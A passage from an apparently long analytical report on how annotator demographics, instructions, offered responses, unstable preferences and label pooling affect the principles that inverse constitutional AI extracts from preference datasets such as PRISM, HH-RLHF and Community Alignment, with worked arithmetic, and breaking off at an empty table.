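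Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, brought this approach closer to model training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, aiming for a balance of gender, age, ethnicity and politics. Each person rated five responses on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which produced 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training, so they contained plenty of objectionable content.

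Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotypically biased than women did. Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness and 58% higher on sensitivity than White participants did. People aged 51–60 found them 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18–30 did. Conservatives rated them higher than liberals did on both emotional awareness and sensitivity. The gap in emotional awareness is 27.9% in the paper's abstract but 27% in its results section, where 27.9% is the gap in sensitivity.

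The differences are probably smaller than these percentages suggest. Ali and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates the odds of a higher rating, after allowing for how strict or lenient each person generally was and for differences between the items they rated. So "18% less toxic" most naturally means that men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, a comparable man's chance would be about 45%. By the same conversion, if a White participant has a 50% chance of calling a response emotionally aware, a Black participant's chance would be about 59%.

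Only seven of the 20 combinations of a characteristic (gender, age, politics or ethnicity) and a rating scale showed a statistically significant effect. Gender had no significant effect on ratings of helpfulness, and politics had none on ratings of toxicity. The study covered a narrow subject, so it's hard to know whether the same groups would differ when rating recipes or computer code. I'd guess that many of the gaps would shrink.

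In PRISM, people rated several models' responses to their own prompts on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the researchers recorded as a score from 1 to 100. If people in some regions gave higher scores in general, every model's score would rise together, so this can't explain why models' ranks change between regions. But ranks can exaggerate differences, because a small change in score can move a model several places when other models have similar scores.

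Kirk and colleagues grouped the opening prompts into 22 topics and found that some aspects of identity predicted which topics people raised, though every topic attracted people from a variety of backgrounds. The topics also differed significantly depending on whether the researchers had asked for a conversation about values, about a controversy or about anything at all.

In PRISM's survey, participants rated the importance of various model qualities from 0 to 100 before their conversations. They mostly agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average ratings between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of about 15. They were much more divided on whether a model should reflect their own values, where the average was 54 and the standard deviation 26. This suggests that changing the annotators would be unlikely to remove a principle about factual accuracy but could easily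 affect one about moral or religious views.

### Why a gap in ratings may not change a choice

Inverse constitutional AI needs to know which of two responses a person preferred, and an average difference in ratings doesn't reveal that. Suppose that a member of group $g$ rates response $i$ as

$$r_{g,i} = q_i + b_g + w_g x_i$$

where $q_i$ is the part of the rating on which the groups agree, $b_g$ is the group's general leniency, $x_i$ measures some feature of the response, such as religious language, and $w_g$ is the weight that the group gives to this feature. The difference between responses A and B is then

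$$r_{g,A} - r_{g,B} = (q_A - q_B) + w_g (x_A - x_B)$$

The leniency term drops out, so if men differ from women only in finding every response a little less toxic, both groups will still pick the same response as the less toxic one, and an algorithm will extract the same principles from their choices. Only a difference in $w_g$, the importance a group attaches to some feature, can make the groups choose differently.

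The main results from Ali and colleagues concern something like $b_g$. They compared the groups' average ratings across all the responses but didn't test whether the groups reacted differently to particular features. Men may have been more lenient about everything, or about only one kind of remark, and the averages aren't enough to tell which. Leniency could still have a small effect when researchers convert ratings into pairs, because a lenient annotator who gives both responses the top mark expresses no preference between them.

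Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models on ratings from particular groups and found that the models' performance differed depending on whose ratings they were trained on. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings did 4.7 points better than those trained on Black participants' ratings. On toxicity, models trained on women's ratings did 3.4 points better than those trained on men's.

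These results don't show that liberals or White people are better annotators. Conservatives and Black participants had already rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, so training on their ratings may have changed the models less. Each response also had only about three raters, so the groups can't all have rated the same responses, and some of the gap may come from differences between the responses rather than between the raters.

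A survey that accompanied Community Alignment avoids both problems. Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples in each of the dataset's five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for writing help or travel advice, and chose among four fixed responses. Two were prepared to express opposite values, a third to express a balance between them, and the fourth was a language model's ordinary answer. Because everyone chose from the same options for a given prompt, general leniency could not affect their choices.

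The survey scored people's choices on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from valuing security to valuing self-expression. In all five countries, most people fell near the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. Americans disagreed among themselves over which answer to an ordinary request was best, as did Indians, so knowing an annotator's country would leave much of that variation unexplained.

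### How much demographics say about one person

Ali and colleagues found similar variation within groups. They measured agreement about toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance. It was 0.38 among both women and men, 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives, and 0.35 among White participants and 0.44 among Black participants. Agreement was too low in all of these groups for one member's opinion to represent the rest.

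*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much annotators' demographics affect whether they label a tweet as sexist. It uses 6,920 tweets in English and Spanish, each labelled by six people from a pool of 725. The annotators also gave their gender, age, ethnicity, education and country. A statistical model separated the influence of these characteristics from differences between tweets and between individual annotators. Demographics accounted for about 8% of the variance in the labels, and the content of the tweet mattered far more.

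The analysis by Mohammadi and colleagues is a useful corrective to studies that report only whether a group difference is statistically significant, because a large enough sample will make even a tiny difference significant. They note that some earlier researchers found clear associations between demographics and labels, while others found very little, especially for gender. The analysis excluded 69 annotators with rare characteristics, so it can't show how the smallest minorities differ from everyone else.

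But 8% is not as negligible as it sounds. Imagine two groups of equal size that label the same tweet, with a share $p_1$ of the first and $p_2$ of the second calling it sexist. If $\bar{p}$ is the average of the two shares, group membership explains this fraction of the variance:

$$\frac{\big((p_1 - p_2)/2\big)^2}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}$$

When opinion is evenly divided overall, explaining 8% of the variance corresponds to shares of about 64% in one group and 36% in the other. This is only a rough translation, because the real analysis involved many overlapping groups and a more complicated model. But it shows that a characteristic can explain little of the variance even when the two groups it defines differ by about 28 percentage points.

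Mohammadi and colleagues also tested whether a language model could use demographics to reproduce people's labels. They told models to answer as a person of a given gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, and compared the results with those of models given no description. The descriptions often didn't improve the match with people's labels, and sometimes made it worse. This fits the idea that demographics predict little about an individual, but the models may also have been poor at imitating people or have relied on stereotypes.

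Age or ethnicity can only be a rough guide to what someone believes, but the values people state when asked directly may also be a poor guide to their choices. In PRISM, participants said before their conversations which qualities mattered to them, and after each conversation which qualities had influenced their choice. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the topic, the models or the design of the task may have interfered. For example, someone who values creativity in general may not want it when asking about a tax form.

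How much these characteristics matter must also depend on the question. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked ten people to choose between two courses of action in each of 2,262 scenarios about topics such as empathy and assertiveness. All ten agreed in some scenarios and split evenly in others. Replacing the annotators would probably change few labels in the unanimous scenarios and many in the evenly split ones. A dataset made up mostly of questions that annotators agree on will therefore make demographics look unimportant, even if they matter a lot for its contested questions.

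The studies are hard to combine because they asked people for different things.

| Study | What people gave | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Ratings on five-point scales | Seven of 20 combinations of characteristic and scale showed a difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Slider ratings of answers to their own prompts | Models' ranks changed between regions |
| Zhang and colleagues, survey | A choice among four fixed responses | Values varied widely within every country |
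| Mohammadi and colleagues | Yes-or-no labels for tweets | Demographics explained about 8% of the variance |

Only the survey had everyone choose between the same responses, which is the kind of evidence that best fits the definition of an inherited bias. But those responses were specially written, and they probably divided people more than a typical pair from a preference dataset would.

### How small differences can change a constitution

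A characteristic that barely predicts one person's choices can still have a large effect on the principles. Suppose that 60% of group X and 45% of group Y prefer a reply with religious comfort to one without it. If the groups are the same size, membership explains only about 2% of the variance in choices. Without knowing anyone's group, the best guess is that everyone prefers the religious reply, which would be right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the group raises this to only 57.5%.

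Suppose that inverse constitutional AI runs on 1,000 pairs, of which 200 contain one religious and one secular reply. If members of group X labelled them all, the principle "select the response that offers religious comfort" would match about 120 of their labels and contradict about 80, for a score of 40. If members of group Y labelled them, it would match 90 and contradict 110, for a score of −20, and the algorithm would discard it. With equal numbers from both groups, it would score only 10 and probably rank below other principles. Each pool would produce a different result, even though almost half of its members might disagree with that result.

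The outcome is sensitive here because the two groups fall on either side of 50%. If 75% of one group and 60% of the other preferred the religious reply, the gap would be just as wide, but the principle would have a positive score in both pools, 100 in one and 40 in the other. It might still be left out of the second pool's constitution if that were limited to five principles. Predicting how a demographic difference will affect a constitution therefore requires knowing how popular the preference is overall, how many pairs it applies to and how the other principles score, as well as the size of the difference.

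Differences between individuals also matter, particularly in small pools. Suppose that people in one demographic group vary in how often they choose the religious reply, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that each annotator labels the same large number of pairs. Two pools of 20 people from that group would then commonly differ by five or six points by chance alone. The difference in odds between men and women in the ratings collected by Ali and colleagues is about as large when converted to a change from a 50% probability.

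In a dataset like HH-RLHF, which had about 20 main contributors, which individuals happened to sign up and keep working may therefore matter as much as which groups they belonged to. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women wouldn't solve this, because ten people can't represent either group. For a pool the size of PRISM's, the same calculation gives chance differences of less than one point, so a consistent difference between groups would be much easier to detect.

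## How instructions and the responses on offer affect labels

Even a large, balanced pool of good annotators can produce misleading labels. The same people would choose differently under different guidelines, and they can only choose between the responses they are shown. On some questions they may have no settled preference, so their answers depend on the wording or on whatever they happen to notice.

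### What developers told their annotators

OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data for InstructGPT, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the instructions changed during the project as the researchers better understood what they wanted to measure.

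The evaluation guidelines define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless". A helpful response answers the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" means American football. A truthful response corrects false premises, so if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should say that she didn't, not that the reasons are unclear. A harmless response treats people with respect and doesn't give bad real-world advice. Annotators could put helpfulness first only if one response was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medicine or law.

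Suppose one response answers a question fully but includes a doubtful claim, while another is accurate but leaves half the question unanswered. The training instructions favour the fuller response, and the evaluation instructions usually favour the accurate one. All 19 annotators who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, so the order of priorities probably affected their labels. Inverse constitutional AI might therefore extract opposite priorities from the two sets of labels. It would also leave out the exception, because three conditions don't fit into a ten-word principle.

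Bai and colleagues let HH-RLHF's annotators rely mostly on their own ideas of "helpful" and "harmful", hoping that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The annotators agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. They did get some guidance from the interface, which displayed basic instructions and linked to more detailed examples, and from the researchers, who discussed difficult cases with about 30 regular workers on Slack. Since a few workers produced most of the data, one Slack message could have influenced many labels.

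In the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, each conversation continued from the response the annotator picked as more harmful, which pushed later turns in a worse direction. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they recommend having annotators choose the better response instead. Asking for the worse response also limits what can be extracted from the labels, because an annotator comparing two replies to a dangerous request doesn't have to consider what an excellent reply would contain, and a bland refusal may do as well as a thoughtful one.

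*HelpSteer2* (2024) relied more on written criteria. It extends an earlier dataset that scored responses on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The paper calls its attributes predominantly objective, but acknowledges that using only US-based annotators may have biased the data.

Community Alignment took the opposite approach. Zhang and colleagues told annotators, under the heading "Personal Opinion Only", to ignore what the company or other people might value and not to let news or social media influence them.

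| Labels | Standard for a good response | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training | OpenAI's instructions | Helpfulness |
| InstructGPT, final evaluations | OpenAI's definitions and rules for trade-offs | Truthfulness and harmlessness |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness half | Mostly the annotator's own idea of "helpful" | Helpfulness, with honesty |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness half | Mostly the annotator's own idea of "harmful" | Harmlessness |
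| HelpSteer2 | Detailed written guidelines | Separate scores for several qualities |
| PRISM | The annotator's own, with no guidelines | Whatever the annotator chose |
| Community Alignment | The annotator's own preferences, values and interests | Whatever the annotator chose |

OpenAI's evaluation guidelines could produce principles that look like the annotators' own taste, such as one against repeating information from the question. The HelpSteer2 instruction to prefer the shorter response in a tie could have the same effect. Asking annotators for their personal opinions avoids this problem, but people told to rank responses by their own values may reward agreement with their views more than they would if asked which response was most accurate.

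Guidelines can't remove all disagreement. Xu and colleagues distinguish errors, such as misreading the task, from legitimate differences of opinion, and argue that clearer guidelines can reduce only the errors. *Diverging Preferences* found disagreement in more than 30% of examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and traced most of it to causes other than error. So even with HelpSteer2's detailed guidelines, the annotators' own preferences could still affect many of the labels.

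### Changing the words

Comparing datasets can't isolate the effect of instructions, because the annotators and responses differ too. The cleanest test would give the same people the same material and change only the wording of the task. The position paper *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of such experiments from psychology. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" rather than a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing.

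People also sometimes choose option A over option B but rate B higher when asked to score them. Researchers turn PRISM's ratings into pairs, so some pairs may have the opposite label from the one the same person would have given in a direct choice.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar effects in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They found three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. One pair was about how to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems, another about how to find weaknesses in an app, and the third about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs.

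| Subject of the pair | Average rating, version A | Average rating, version B | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |
| App security | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Goldman Sachs | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |

Many individuals changed their ratings of the app prompts, but the changes went in both directions and almost cancelled out, so they would mostly average away in a constitution extracted from a large pool of annotators. Ratings of the reactor prompts shifted by 15 points in one direction, and adding annotators wouldn't remove that shift. If wording changed people's choices between responses in the same way, an algorithm could extract a principle that appears to be about danger but is really about alarming vocabulary.

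However, the reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One is about ignoring alarms to increase reactivity rapidly, and the other is about maximising power output, which sounds more like ordinary engineering. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that any difference in wording could be meaningful, and that one researcher made these judgements.

They also surveyed 15 people. The survey included two pairs of equivalent harm prompts, whose average ratings differed by 17.7 points, and the difference was statistically significant for one of the pairs. About 13% of participants (two people) changed a rating by 15 points or more. These results are hard to reconcile, because the average for one pair must have moved by more than 20 points, which would require very large changes from those two people and smaller changes from others. Another example in the survey kept the response the same but changed the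 question from how much people "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it. This is closer to a test of annotation instructions, but the reported results cover only the harm prompts.

The order in which responses are shown needs a similar test. HelpSteer2's annotators favoured Response 2, and showing the same person both orders would reveal whether this was because of its position or its quality. Ghafouri and colleagues propose measuring how often people choose the same response in both orders.

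### Choosing from what is there

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. If both responses in every pair are secular, the labels can't show whether anyone would have preferred a religious one. Movva and colleagues used an automated method to find the main ways paired responses differ, and this step doesn't use the labels.

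PRISM and Community Alignment both asked people to talk to a model about something important to them or that represented their values, but the responses they offered varied in different ways. In PRISM, responses differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. On abortion, for instance, one response might give substantive information while another declined to answer. In Community Alignment, the style was fairly consistent, but the content differed in whether it mentioned the environment, recommended practical steps or a change of mindset, or took an optimistic view.

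Movva and colleagues think the likely reason is how the responses were produced. Kirk and colleagues sampled PRISM's opening responses independently from 21 models. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues had a single model write several responses together and prompted it to represent diverse values. Models trained in similar ways tend to give similar advice, even if some are chattier or more cautious than others, whereas a model that writes its responses together can make them different from one another.

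Some of the difference between the datasets may come from their prompts. PRISM used the instruction about values for only a third of its planned conversations. Another third were about controversial subjects, which probably attract more refusals, and the rest could be about anything. Community Alignment also included prompts prepared in advance, and the model that drafted them was instructed to avoid politics, physical health and several other sensitive subjects.

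To deal with this problem, Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's opening prompts and created three datasets that differed only in the responses. One used independent samples from a single model, another used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used sets of responses that a single model wrote together to represent diverse values. A GPT-4o judge then labelled all three datasets, always choosing the response that best expressed a particular value. This imitates an annotator with a firm preference, so any failure to learn that preference should come mostly from the responses.

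They trained models on each dataset and measured how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original model did. A result of 50% means training made no difference. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised training followed by direct preference optimization.

| Value the judge preferred | One model, independent samples | 21 models, original PRISM responses | One model, diverse sets |
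|---|---|---|---|
| Secular | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |
| Security | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |

Zhang and colleagues tried four training methods on two models, and the diverse sets gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, method and model. This is strong evidence that the choice of responses can hide a preference even when every label follows it. The experiment is limited for this report's purposes because a language model both supplied the labels and scored the results, and because the researchers trained models instead of extracting principles.

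The same problem should affect extraction, though. On everyday prompts, only 15% of independently sampled sets of four responses contained one that expressed traditional values, averaged across models. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%. If each of the sets with a traditional response has exactly one, and researchers draw one random pair from every set, the traditional response will be in half of the pairs drawn from those sets. A principle about traditional values would then have coverage of 7.5% with independent sampling and 30% with diverse sets. With its default settings, inverse constitutional AI would discard the principle under independent sampling, even if every annotator agreed with it.

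Adding a response can also change which values people appear to favour. In the survey that accompanied Community Alignment, Americans chose the fourth option, a language model's ordinary answer, 61% of the time and Indians 35%. These answers overwhelmingly expressed self-expression values, so people often had two such options and only one that emphasised security. The same participants, responding to the same prompts, appeared to favour self-expression more when Zhang and colleagues counted choices of the ordinary answer than when the researchers excluded them.

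Deliberately varying the responses on offer can also have side effects on the labels. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win, after allowing for length. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After looking at the examples, they concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. An algorithm could easily extract "select the response that avoids environmental concerns" from these choices, and a model that followed this rule would do badly when someone asked about the environment.

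Developers also remove variety from the responses on purpose. Kirk and colleagues told PRISM's models to keep their responses to 50 words or fewer, partly so that length wouldn't influence people's choices. If a constitution extracted from PRISM contains no principle about length, that is only weak evidence that the participants didn't care about length.

In HH-RLHF, earlier labels helped determine which responses later annotators saw. The initial helpfulness data contained 44,000 comparisons. A further 52,000 used responses that a preference model, trained on the initial data, had selected as the best of several attempts (usually 16). Another 22,000 included responses from models that had already gone through RLHF. So well over half of the comparisons involved a model that earlier labels had shaped. If the early annotators disliked some trait, it would have become rarer in later pairs, and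 annotators who liked it would have had fewer chances to choose it.

### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri and colleagues make the more basic objection that some labels don't reflect a preference at all. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions often changed almost at random between surveys. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but gave an answer anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time, and from measurement artifacts, such as misunderstandings of the task.

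Annotators can also have stable preferences but understand the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Repeating the question won't reveal these differences, because each annotator will answer consistently.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by looking for cases where one person had rated very similar material more than once. They found 683 such pairs in PRISM, and in 136 of them the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But in 71 of those 136, the responses weren't identical, so the person may have had a good reason to rate them differently. Only 44 cases had the same prompt, response and model.

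The researchers classified 25 of these 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. These classifications depend on the researchers' judgement. PRISM contains more than 68,000 rated responses, so the 44 cases show that unstable ratings exist but not that they are common.

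People's ratings can change without changing which response they prefer, since a shift in someone's general leniency affects both responses equally. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than giving an abstract opinion, and that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. They are more worried about judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support.

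For PluriHarms, they calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of an equal number of their ratings, drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme vary as much as their ratings of unrelated prompts. Most people's average ratio was below 1. Age, politics, ethnicity and other characteristics explained almost none of the differences between people, so developers couldn't avoid inconsistent annotators by recruiting from particular groups.

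The ratio is a questionable measure of instability. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 100 will look perfectly consistent, while someone who judges more carefully, giving a low rating to a question about preventing it and a high one to a request for methods, will look less consistent.

The paper reports that removing high-inconsistency annotators flipped the majority harm judgement for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. In its more detailed analysis, however, 13.2 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, who gave lower harm ratings. Removing the less consistent half would therefore raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

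The 18.6% is also hard to trace. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Seventeen prompts changed category when panels were drawn from the consistent half of annotators instead of from everyone, and 11 changed when panels were drawn from the inconsistent half. Together these 28 prompts would be 18.6% of a set of about 150. If the figure combines both counts, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the category of only about 11% of prompts.

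Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model, and that they don't know how common these problems are in other datasets. Filtering could also create bias, because the less consistent annotators were more permissive and removing them would probably make an extracted constitution stricter. Some of these annotators may have had unstable views, but others may have sincerely thought the prompts were less harmful.

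If unstable labels are effectively random, they weaken a principle without reversing it. When a share $u$ of the labels that a principle covers are random, its expected score in inverse constitutional AI falls to $(1-u)$ times its value with stable labels. Suppose a principle about political neutrality applies to 300 pairs and would match 80% of settled preferences, for a score of 180. If half of the labels are random, the expected score drops to 90, below the 108 that the weak but broad preference for more detail scored in the earlier example. People probably have steadier views about formatting than about neutrality, so instability is another reason to expect constitutions to emphasise style.

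Different readings of "helpful" would be harder to notice. Suppose that each of 200 pairs contains one informative response and one comforting response, and that 60% of annotators take "helpful" to mean informative. The principle "select the more informative response" would score 40 and might enter the constitution. It would look like a majority preference, although the other 40% may have been answering a different question rather than disagreeing with it. Recruiting more annotators from the same population would only give a more precise estimate of the 60–40 split, whereas a clear definition of "helpful" could remove the split.

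## How pooling labels decides whose principles survive

Inverse constitutional AI gives each principle a single score, even when annotators disagree about what makes a response better. The score ignores who gave which label, so a group's influence depends mainly on how many labels it supplied and how consistently its members chose. This follows from how the score is calculated, but there is much less evidence from real groups. The results of the best-known experiment on demographic groups may reflect the two language models being rated more than the people who rated them.

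### The arithmetic of a mixed pool

A principle with coverage $k$ and accuracy $a$ scores $Nk(2a-1)$ on $N$ pairs. Suppose that two groups label the data and group 1 supplies a share $w$ of the labels. If the principle matches a share $a_1$ of group 1's choices and $a_2$ of group 2's, its overall accuracy is

$$a = w a_1 + (1-w) a_2$$

and its score is

$$Nk(2a-1) = w \cdot Nk(2a_1-1) + (1-w) \cdot Nk(2a_2-1)$$

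A principle's pooled score is a weighted average of the scores it would get if each group alone labelled all the pairs. This assumes that both groups label similar pairs, so that the principle applies equally often to each group's share.

In an invented dataset of 1,000 pairs, the principle "prefer the shorter response" applies to 600. Group 1 picks the shorter response 80% of the time and group 2 picks it 35% of the time.

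| Group 1's share of the labels | Accuracy of the principle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35% | −180 |
| 30% | 48.5% | −18 |
| 33.3% | 50% | 0 |
| 50% | 57.5% | 90 |
| 100% | 80% | 360 |

With 30% of the labels from group 1, the algorithm drops the principle. With 50%, the principle scores 90 and may enter the constitution. The switch comes where the overall accuracy is exactly one half, which happens when

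$$w = \frac{1/2 - a_2}{a_1 - a_2} = \frac{0.15}{0.45} = \frac{1}{3}$$

So a group that supplies only 40% of the labels can make the pooled preference favour short responses, because its members choose them more consistently than the others choose long ones. Consistency is a poor measure of how much people care, which weakens the defence that pooling gives more weight to those who care more. Someone may pick the shorter response every time out of mild impatience, while someone else agonises over each pair and chooses the longer one about two thirds of the time.

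The opposite principle, "prefer the longer response", has the same score with the sign reversed. If a principle needs a score of 60 to make the final list, the brevity principle gets in when group 1 supplies more than about 44% of the labels, and the length principle gets in when group 1 supplies less than about 22%. Between those two shares, the constitution contains no principle about length. An auditor could easily conclude that the annotators had no preference about it, when both groups did and their preferences mostly cancelled out.

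Chance also matters near the switch, because the score varies between samples of 600 relevant pairs even if the true accuracies stay fixed. The standard deviation is about 24, so a principle with an expected score of −18 would come out positive slightly more than one time in five.

Some datasets have several labels per pair, which their makers reduce to a majority verdict before anyone extracts principles. This exaggerates whichever preference is ahead. Suppose four annotators drawn at random from the 50–50 pool label each pair independently, and a coin toss breaks ties, which is how Findeis and colleagues prepared the AlpacaEval labels. The majority then favours the shorter response in about 61% of the relevant pairs instead of 57.5%, and the score rises from 90 to 134. More labels per pair make the verdicts more reliable, but with hundreds of annotators per pair, nearly every verdict would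 favour the shorter response, and group 2's preference would almost disappear from the data even though the pool is divided.

### Preferences about rare subjects

The example assumes that the principle applies often. Now suppose that group 1 supplies 20% of the labels in a dataset where people write their own prompts, as in PRISM or Chatbot Arena, and that a fifth of group 1's conversations are about religion, a subject the other annotators never raise. A principle about religious advice applies to 4% of the pairs, or 40 out of 1,000, so the 10% minimum removes it even if it matches all 40 labels. If group 1 alone had labelled 1,000 pairs, the same principle would have covered 200 of them and scored 200, probably enough to make the list.

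Removing the minimum wouldn't help much, because the score itself favours broad principles. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for measuring which traits people reward, divides the same score by the number of pairs to get a measure called strength, $k(2a-1)$. The researchers also ranked traits in 10,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons without the coverage weight, $k$, and being more offensive came first. That trait applied to just 70 comparisons, but in about 87% of them voters picked the response that a language model judged more offensive. Its strength was only 0.005, compared with 0.17 for structured formatting, which applied to 7,082 comparisons. The researchers prefer the weighted ranking because widely relevant traits are more informative for most users. That seems reasonable for a general summary, but someone looking for harmful preferences would surely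 want to know about the 70 comparisons.

The case for a minimum coverage is that many narrow principles fit the labels by chance. In their tests of the original method, Clifford and colleagues selected 30 principles per run for their joint accuracy. In 16 of 18 runs, the median selected principle applied to less than 10% of the training pairs. In one run on AlpacaEval, the median coverage was 0.4%, or about two of 520 pairs. The median accuracy was 100% on the training pairs but about 60% on unseen ones.

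Choosing principles one at a time improved accuracy on the training pairs but not on unseen pairs. On the training pairs, a majority vote of these principles reproduced 70.5% of the labels, compared with 66.8% for principles chosen by the original score. On unseen pairs, the figures were 61.5% and 62.7%. The lists were more varied, which is useful to a reader, but they showed little sign of capturing preferences that the simpler ranking missed.

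Requiring a principle to cover a minimum share of pairs can't separate lucky guesses from real minority preferences. It would be better to require a minimum number of pairs and test whether the principle's accuracy could be due to chance. A principle that covers 4% of 10,000 pairs applies to 400 of them, and if it matches 90% of those labels, luck is not a plausible explanation.

### Two groups from PRISM

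In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis and colleagues tried to explain the preferences of two real groups. The PRISM researchers had found that people born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high, and that people born in another ranked Llama-2-7b unusually low. Findeis and colleagues call these groups A and B and don't name the regions. They took 30 pairs in which someone from Group A preferred Mistral-7b to another model, and 80 in which someone from Group B preferred another model to Llama-2-7b. They extracted a constitution from each set and tested both constitutions on both sets, with six runs on GPT-4o.

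| Labels | Group A's constitution | Group B's constitution | No constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, 30 pairs | 77% | 50% | 58% |
| Group B, 80 pairs | 38% | 61% | 57% |

Each constitution fitted its own group best. Group A's constitutions hardly varied between runs. The best, median and worst all favoured responses that are "concise and to the point" and contained a principle against redundancy. Group B's were more mixed. Several principles favoured more detailed descriptions or steps, while others, presumably drawn from particular conversations, favoured mentioning "advanced technology and knowledge" or emphasising "freshness and deliciousness".

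The result for Group B is weak. There were too few pairs to hold any back for testing, so each constitution was tested on the same labels that produced it, which gave it an advantage. Even so, Group B's constitution beat the model without one by only about four percentage points, or three to four pairs out of 80, and its worst run was slightly below that model's average.

A more serious problem is how Findeis and colleagues chose the pairs. In all 30 of Group A's pairs, the preferred response came from Mistral-7b. The rule "choose Mistral-7b" would reproduce every label, whatever the people in Group A valued, so the algorithm could succeed just by describing how that model's answers differ from the others. If Mistral-7b tends to be concise, the algorithm would probably have produced much the same constitution from 30 pairs in which any other group had chosen Mistral-7b. Group A was more inclined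 to choose this model than other people were, but only the rankings show this.

The same goes for Llama-2-7b. When the judge followed Group A's constitution on Group B's pairs, it agreed with 38% of the labels, so it picked Llama-2-7b's response in the other 62%. Since that constitution is mostly about brevity, Llama-2-7b's response was probably the shorter one in most of these pairs. PRISM's participants as a whole leaned towards longer responses. In a separate test by Findeis and colleagues, a principle favouring "overly lengthy" responses matched about 58% of the labels it applied to. Group B's apparent taste for detail could therefore be one that most participants shared.

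Group A is more interesting because a preference for concise answers would go against the general trend. A group that strongly preferred brevity might well rank a concise model like Mistral-7b higher than other people do. But Group A could also like Mistral-7b for other reasons, such as its tone or its willingness to answer. One test would be to leave Mistral-7b out and see whether people in Group A still choose shorter responses more often than others do among the remaining models.

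The poor transfer between groups is also ambiguous. The groups may want different things, or principles about freshness may not help the judge choose between two answers about something else. In this experiment, Findeis and colleagues told the judge to choose at random when none of the principles applied, rather than follow its own opinion. A constitution that didn't cover the other group's topics would therefore agree with about half of that group's labels, and Group B's constitution agreed with exactly 50% of Group A's.

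### Two people from Chatbot Arena

The experiment with two individual Chatbot Arena users has similar weaknesses and is even smaller. Each constitution had three principles, and the percentages imply that User A gave 12 labels and User B gave 9.

| Labels | User A's constitution | User B's constitution | No constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
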